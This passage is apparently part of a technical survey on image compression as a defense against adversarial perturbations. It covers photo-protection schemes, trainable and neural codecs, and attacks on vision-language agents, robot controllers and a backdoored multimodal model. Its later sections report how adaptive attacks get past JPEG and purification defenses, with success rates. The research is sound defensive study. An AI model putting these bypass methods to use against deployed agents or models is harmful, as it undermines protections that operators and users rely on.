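| 60 | 0.156 | 0.304 | 0.320 |
| 50 | 0.241 | 0.194 | 0.339 |

MetaCloak-JPEG has the highest loss in every row, on average 0.12 higher than PhotoGuard's. The gain is largest at quality 100 and smallest at quality 60, although the paper's text places the largest gains at low quality. PhotoGuard has a lower loss than the unprotected pictures at five of the nine qualities, all 90 or lower. This fits the finding of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues that PhotoGuard's protection fades at about quality 90.

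However, the measurements are very noisy. The values for unprotected pictures range from 0.123 to 0.244 with no clear trend, a spread as large as the average gain. Each figure is a mean over eight random draws, and the standard deviation for MetaCloak-JPEG is between 0.13 and 0.18. The loss was higher in all nine comparisons, so a real difference is likely, but its size at any one quality is uncertain.

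The test covered only four faces, and nobody ran DreamBooth on the protected pictures to see whether it still produced convincing fakes. The paper acknowledges both limits and describes itself as a proof of concept. It also doesn't compare the method with a version that omits gradients through JPEG, which would show what the new layer contributes. The paper wrongly claims to be the first to make perturbations robust by passing gradients through compression. Shin and Song did so in 2017, and *TAFIM* applied the idea to protecting faces in 2021.

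### Who moves last

JPEG compression at an ordinary quality was a weak defense for classifiers but an effective attack on PhotoGuard. This is because an attacker who wants to fool a classifier can study its defenses before computing a perturbation. People protecting their photographs must choose a perturbation before posting them, and anyone who downloads the pictures can then compress them.

Someone trying to remove a protective perturbation can try several JPEG quality factors and keep the best result, with no penalty for failed attempts. They can also save the pictures and wait for better tools, while the owner can't update copies already in circulation. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that a protective perturbation has to withstand all future removal methods, which they consider nearly impossible. Fooling classifiers on JPEG-compressed images is therefore poor evidence that a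 protection will last.

A perturbation can survive a platform's routine compression much more easily than a deliberate attempt to remove it. Users can measure the platform's settings, as the Facebook test did, and a perturbation designed for those settings has a good chance of surviving. *MetaCloak-JPEG* covers this case with qualities from 50 to 95, but it reports no test against someone who deliberately uses stronger compression, another codec or a denoising network.

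Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also give a more general reason to doubt such protections. If a person can still recognize the subject of a protected photograph, the photograph must still contain the information needed to recognize it, and human vision shows that some process can extract that information. A program that does so with little compute may not exist for every perturbation, but saving the picture as a JPEG was enough to bypass PhotoGuard.

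## Trainable codecs, learned codecs and vision-language models, 2021 to 2026

Researchers have kept proposing compression as a defense, although Shin and Song bypassed it in 2017. Most newer proposals change the compressor. Some train JPEG's quantization steps together with the classifier, and others replace JPEG with a neural network. Researchers have also begun applying ordinary JPEG to images before passing them to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text.

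### A JPEG layer trained with the classifier

Feature Distillation and similar defenses set their quantization steps by a rule. JPEG-DL, the method introduced in *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (ICLR 2025), learns them during training. It inserts a JPEG layer between the image and the network. The layer has 64 quantization steps for brightness and 64 for color, and gradient descent adjusts all 128 along with the network's weights.

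Rounding would stop the gradient, so JPEG-DL uses a "soft quantizer" that outputs a weighted average of the permitted values. For a coefficient z and a quantization step q, the multiple iq gets the weight

P(iq | z) = exp(−α(z − iq)²) / Σⱼ exp(−α(z − jq)²)

and the output is Σᵢ iq · P(iq | z). A larger α gives more weight to the nearest multiple. With q = 1 and α = 5, a coefficient of 1.25 gives a weight of 0.92 to the value 1 and 0.08 to the value 2, so the output is 1.08. The slope at that point is 0.71.

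This layer and the network form one differentiable model, so an attacker needs no substitute for the layer. An ordinary gradient attack already accounts for the compression. Any robustness has to come from what the model has learned, and researchers can measure it as they would for any other network. The gradient can still be misleading if the quantizer is very sharp. With α = 20, the slope at 1.25 falls to about 0.002.

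JPEG-DL is designed mainly to improve accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, it raised the accuracy of seven networks by 0.67 to 1.55 percentage points. Gains were larger on small datasets with similar-looking classes. For example, a DenseNet's accuracy on flower species rose from 51.32% to 72.22%.

On ImageNet the gains were only 0.23 to 0.38 points, and quantization can hardly explain them. The paper sets αq² to 0.7 for ImageNet, where the soft quantizer barely rounds. For example, a coefficient of 1.25 steps is still 1.25 to four decimal places afterward. If the code uses the published setting, the layer leaves almost every image unchanged.

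The evidence on JPEG-DL's robustness is limited to FGSM and five-step PGD attacks on two CIFAR-100 networks, with budgets of 1 to 4 gray levels. JPEG-DL improved accuracy by up to 15% under FGSM and up to 6% under PGD. The attacks presumably used gradients through the JPEG layer, since it is part of the model, but five steps are few. The smaller gain under PGD, the stronger attack, suggests that more steps might reduce the gain further.

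### Neural codecs

A neural codec has the same three stages as JPEG. An encoder network converts the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent code, which takes the place of the DCT coefficients. The codec rounds these numbers, and a decoder network reconstructs a picture from the rounded values. Developers train both networks to minimize a loss of the form

rate + λ · distortion − β · realism

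Rate is the number of bits needed to store the code, and distortion is the difference between the reconstruction and the original. Realism measures how closely reconstructions as a group resemble real photographs. A codec trained for realism may lose the exact texture of a tree's leaves and fill in a plausible one. This could help a defense, because the invented texture replaces fine detail where a perturbation might have survived.

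Compression networks of this kind were already used as a defense in 2019. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes one from that year, ComDefend, which compresses the image with one network and reconstructs it with a second. Later codecs produce much better pictures from fewer bits. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025), Räber, Plesner and colleagues tested two of them, ELIC and HiFiC, of which only HiFiC aims for realism. They used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT) on Imagenette, the ten-class subset of ImageNet.

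The table gives accuracy under ten steps of iterated FGSM with a budget of 4 gray levels. Räber and colleagues call the static attack "black-box," although it uses the classifier's gradients.

| Defense | ResNet-50, static | ResNet-50, adaptive | ViT, static | ViT, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | | 3.5% | |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 99.2% | 29.0% | 89.5% | 11.4% |
| ELIC | 98.0% | 53.8% | 98.1% | 50.0% |
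| HiFiC | 97.1% | 37.9% | 99.1% | 26.2% |

Against the static attack, all three defenses restored nearly all of the ResNet's accuracy. The neural codecs were clearly better than JPEG only with the transformer, and their advantage grew with the attack budget. At a budget of 8 gray levels, the transformer's accuracy was 56.5% with JPEG but above 96% with either neural codec. The adaptive attack passed gradients through the codec and removed much of the protection. ELIC did best, but the transformer's accuracy with it fell to 19.6% at 8 gray levels.

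The comparison doesn't hold compression constant. ELIC and HiFiC used about 0.15 bits per pixel, roughly a fifth of JPEG's rate. They were fast enough for practical use, at 14 milliseconds per image including classification, compared with 8 for JPEG and 5 with no defense.

### Compressing many times

Räber and colleagues also compressed and decompressed each image several times. With five rounds of JPEG, accuracy on Imagenette was above 90% at 8 gray levels, even though the attack passed gradients through every round. They concluded that repetition greatly strengthens the defense.

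Four months later, the same group showed in *Keep It Real* that this was mostly an illusion. They attacked repeated JPEG on ImageNet at the same budget but varied the number of rounds in the attacker's copy of the defense.

| Rounds in the defense | Rounds in the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 67.92% |
| 50 | 10 | 58.76% |
| 50 | 5 | 43.56% |
| 50 | 1 | 7.10% |
| 1 | 1 | 5.50% |
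| 0 | 25 | 78.94% |

An attacker who modeled a single round defeated all 50 rounds, while one who modeled the defense exactly had almost no success. In the last row, perturbations computed through 25 rounds barely affected an undefended classifier that was 80.64% accurate on clean images, which shows that the gradient through many rounds is useless to an attacker.

The differentiable JPEG probably explains this. After one round of compression, most coefficients lie close to whole multiples of their quantization steps, where the cubic that Shin and Song substituted for rounding has a slope near zero. Each further round multiplies the gradient by more slopes near zero. But real JPEG hardly changes an image already compressed at the same setting, so a perturbation that survives the first round usually survives the rest.

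### Realistic reconstructions

*Keep It Real* then tested more codecs on ImageNet with several adaptive attacks on each. One attack used the codec's own gradient, one treated the codec as the identity function, and one used the gradient of a small network trained to imitate the codec. The table gives the ResNet-50's accuracy at 4 gray levels. CRDR lets users set the degree of realism, and Hyperprior is an older codec trained only for low distortion.

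| Codec | Clean | Static attack | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 5.19% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 0.98% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 58.79% | 16.43% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 34.50% |

The Hyperprior results show why one adaptive attack is not enough to test a defense. Attacking through the codec's own gradient left accuracy at 78.84%, about the same as without an attack, and replacing that gradient with random noise gave a similar result. Using the imitation network's gradient lowered accuracy to 0.98%. For CRDR at high realism, the codec's own gradient was more effective, lowering accuracy to 35.88%, compared with 47.62% for the imitation network's gradient.

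CRDR's advantage shrank when the attacker ran more steps. In a test on 5,000 images with PGD at 4 gray levels, accuracy at high realism was 36.10% after ten steps, 20.84% after 100 and 19.22% after 400. After 400 steps, accuracy was 7.68% at low realism and 0.26% with JPEG. Part of the gap between the two CRDR settings comes from clean accuracy, which was 16 points higher at high realism. But the high-realism setting also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy, 31% compared with 17%.

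The paper argues that realism makes a codec harder to attack rather than merely hiding the gradient. Its best evidence is that accuracy fell to 1.30% at 16 gray levels, which shows that the attack could use the gradient. However, the paper also found some gradient masking in CRDR, since attacks on repeated CRDR worked better when they modeled fewer rounds. The 19.22% accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit that a better attack may lower. CRDR also lowered accuracy on clean images by almost 19 points, a serious drawback for an operator.

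Neural codecs can themselves be attacked. The survey *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) covers attacks that use a codec's gradients to make it misbehave. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) criticizes an earlier defense of such codecs because it was evaluated with attacks that did not take the defense into account, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle.

### Adversarial training for comparison

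The main alternative to preprocessing is adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify adversarial images correctly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such networks with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's most robust ImageNet model has a clean accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12% against perturbations of up to 4 gray levels. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere.

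That is more than three times the robust accuracy of high-realism CRDR after 400 steps, and clean accuracy is also higher. AutoAttack is generally harder to withstand than PGD alone, so the real difference may be larger. However, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel found that the 30 ImageNet models on the leaderboard were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same architecture.

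Adding compression to such a network doesn't help. *Keep It Real* put CRDR in front of 11 top models from RobustBench, and all of them did worse. Clean accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points, and accuracy under a PGD attack at 4 gray levels fell by 4 to 6 points. The codec may discard features that these networks learned to rely on.

### Images given to vision-language models

Many vision-language models now work as agents that use screenshots to choose what to click or buy. A manipulated picture on a web page could change that choice. An operator who can't retrain the model can still compress the images it receives. Several papers from 2026 tested this defense, mostly as a side experiment in work on attacks, but few included an adaptive attacker.

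*Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) studied models with a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker trains into the model and a suitable image can trigger. *DRIFT: Derailing Denoising Trajectories of Flow-Matching VLAs* (2026), unrelated to the 2025 defense of the same name, attacked models that control robots from camera images and instructions. The third test in the table uses PRAC, an attack on agents. Lin, Guo and colleagues report its results in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026). The figures are attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender.

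| Target | Preprocessing | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent (PRAC) | JPEG, quality 75 | 21.6% | 53.3% |
| Robot control | JPEG, quality 50 | 2% | 28.7% |
| Model with a backdoor | JPEG, several qualities | 0% | 82.5% to 93.0% |
| Model with a backdoor | Stronger blurs | 0% | 97.0% to 98.0% |
| Model with a backdoor | 4-bit color | 0% | about 99% |

Without preprocessing, the PRAC attack succeeded in 93.3% of cases and the backdoor attack in 98.9%. Preprocessing protected strongly against static attacks in every row, but with the backdoored model it lost nearly all of that protection once the attacker took the preprocessing into account. Color-depth reduction was unreliable even against the static attack, which still succeeded in 82.0% of cases at 5 bits.

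JPEG was a more effective defense in the robot test, but milder compression helped much less. At quality 75 or higher, the static attack still succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases on two of the four groups of tasks. The paper describes JPEG as a simple mitigation, not a general defense against adaptive attacks. The paper's attack alters a patch of the scene, so the result may not apply to perturbations of a whole image.

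In the most careful of these experiments, Lin and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B choose a requested product from five on a shop page, and the attacker altered the photo of a wrong one. The perturbation budget was 64 gray levels, which is clearly visible but left the products recognizable. Most attack images in the static test came from attackers who did not know the defense but had made their perturbations low in frequency or resistant to ordinary web processing.

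Against these images, the agent chose correctly on 40.0% of 60 pages with JPEG at quality 60, and on 36.7% with 3-bit color. An adaptive attack reduced accuracy with JPEG to 8.3%, or five pages. Images that had already survived random compression therefore caused much of the drop in accuracy before the attacker knew about the defense.

The same study tested diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then remove it with an image-generating network. One purifier lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points, the same as JPEG, and kept 87.5% accuracy in the static test and 57.5% in the adaptive one. A stronger setting kept 80.8% in the adaptive test but lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points. Lin and colleagues treat the adaptive figures as upper limits, because a purifier's random noise makes its gradients hard to follow. Even so, a simple JPEG step clearly isn't the best preprocessing defense,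 though the purifier is slower, taking about a second per run on a page.

### The cost in ordinary performance

Mild JPEG compression may reduce an agent's accuracy only slightly, depending on the model. *MissClick* (2026) tested two models that convert an instruction into a position on the screen. JPEG at quality 75 lowered one model's accuracy from 88.29% to 87.50% and the other's from 84.20% to 79.25%. It also reduced the success rate of targeted attacks to below 5% on both. The attacks were static, so according to the paper the result doesn't establish robustness against an adaptive attacker.

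Defenses lower accuracy on clean images more when the attacker has prepared for compression. *SteeringFrames* (2026) tested images that push a model toward harmful answers. Its ordinary attack images lost most of their effect after JPEG compression at quality 100 or a very slight blur, and the model's accuracy on questions about clean images stayed at 70%. Against images hardened to survive such processing, the defender had to use JPEG at quality 10, which lowered accuracy to 60%, or a stronger blur, which lowered it to 64%.

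Strong compression is especially awkward for images that contain text, because the defender has to preserve the same detail that an attacker wants to alter. A classifier can often recognize a dog in a blurred picture, but an agent may need to read a price or a street sign a few pixels high. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with questions about text in photographs, perturbing only the text strokes changed the answer in 64% of cases, while perturbing an equally large area elsewhere changed it in 5%.

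### Attackers who don't adapt

Compression still helps against perturbations made without accounting for preprocessing, whether they were made for the undefended model or a different one. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) says that such preprocessing is lightweight and needs no retraining, but typically gives only partial protection against adaptive attackers.

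Most real attackers are probably static, since few can see a company's preprocessing code, but they may not need to see it to get past these defenses. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested transferred attacks, computed on other models, against six commercial vision-language models. Its own attack still succeeded in 80.3% of cases after JPEG compression at quality 75 and in 77.8% after reduction to 4-bit color. Two older attacks succeeded in 64.0% and 55.7% of cases after JPEG compression. Perturbations that work on a network their maker has never seen may not depend on the exact pixel values that mild compression changes.
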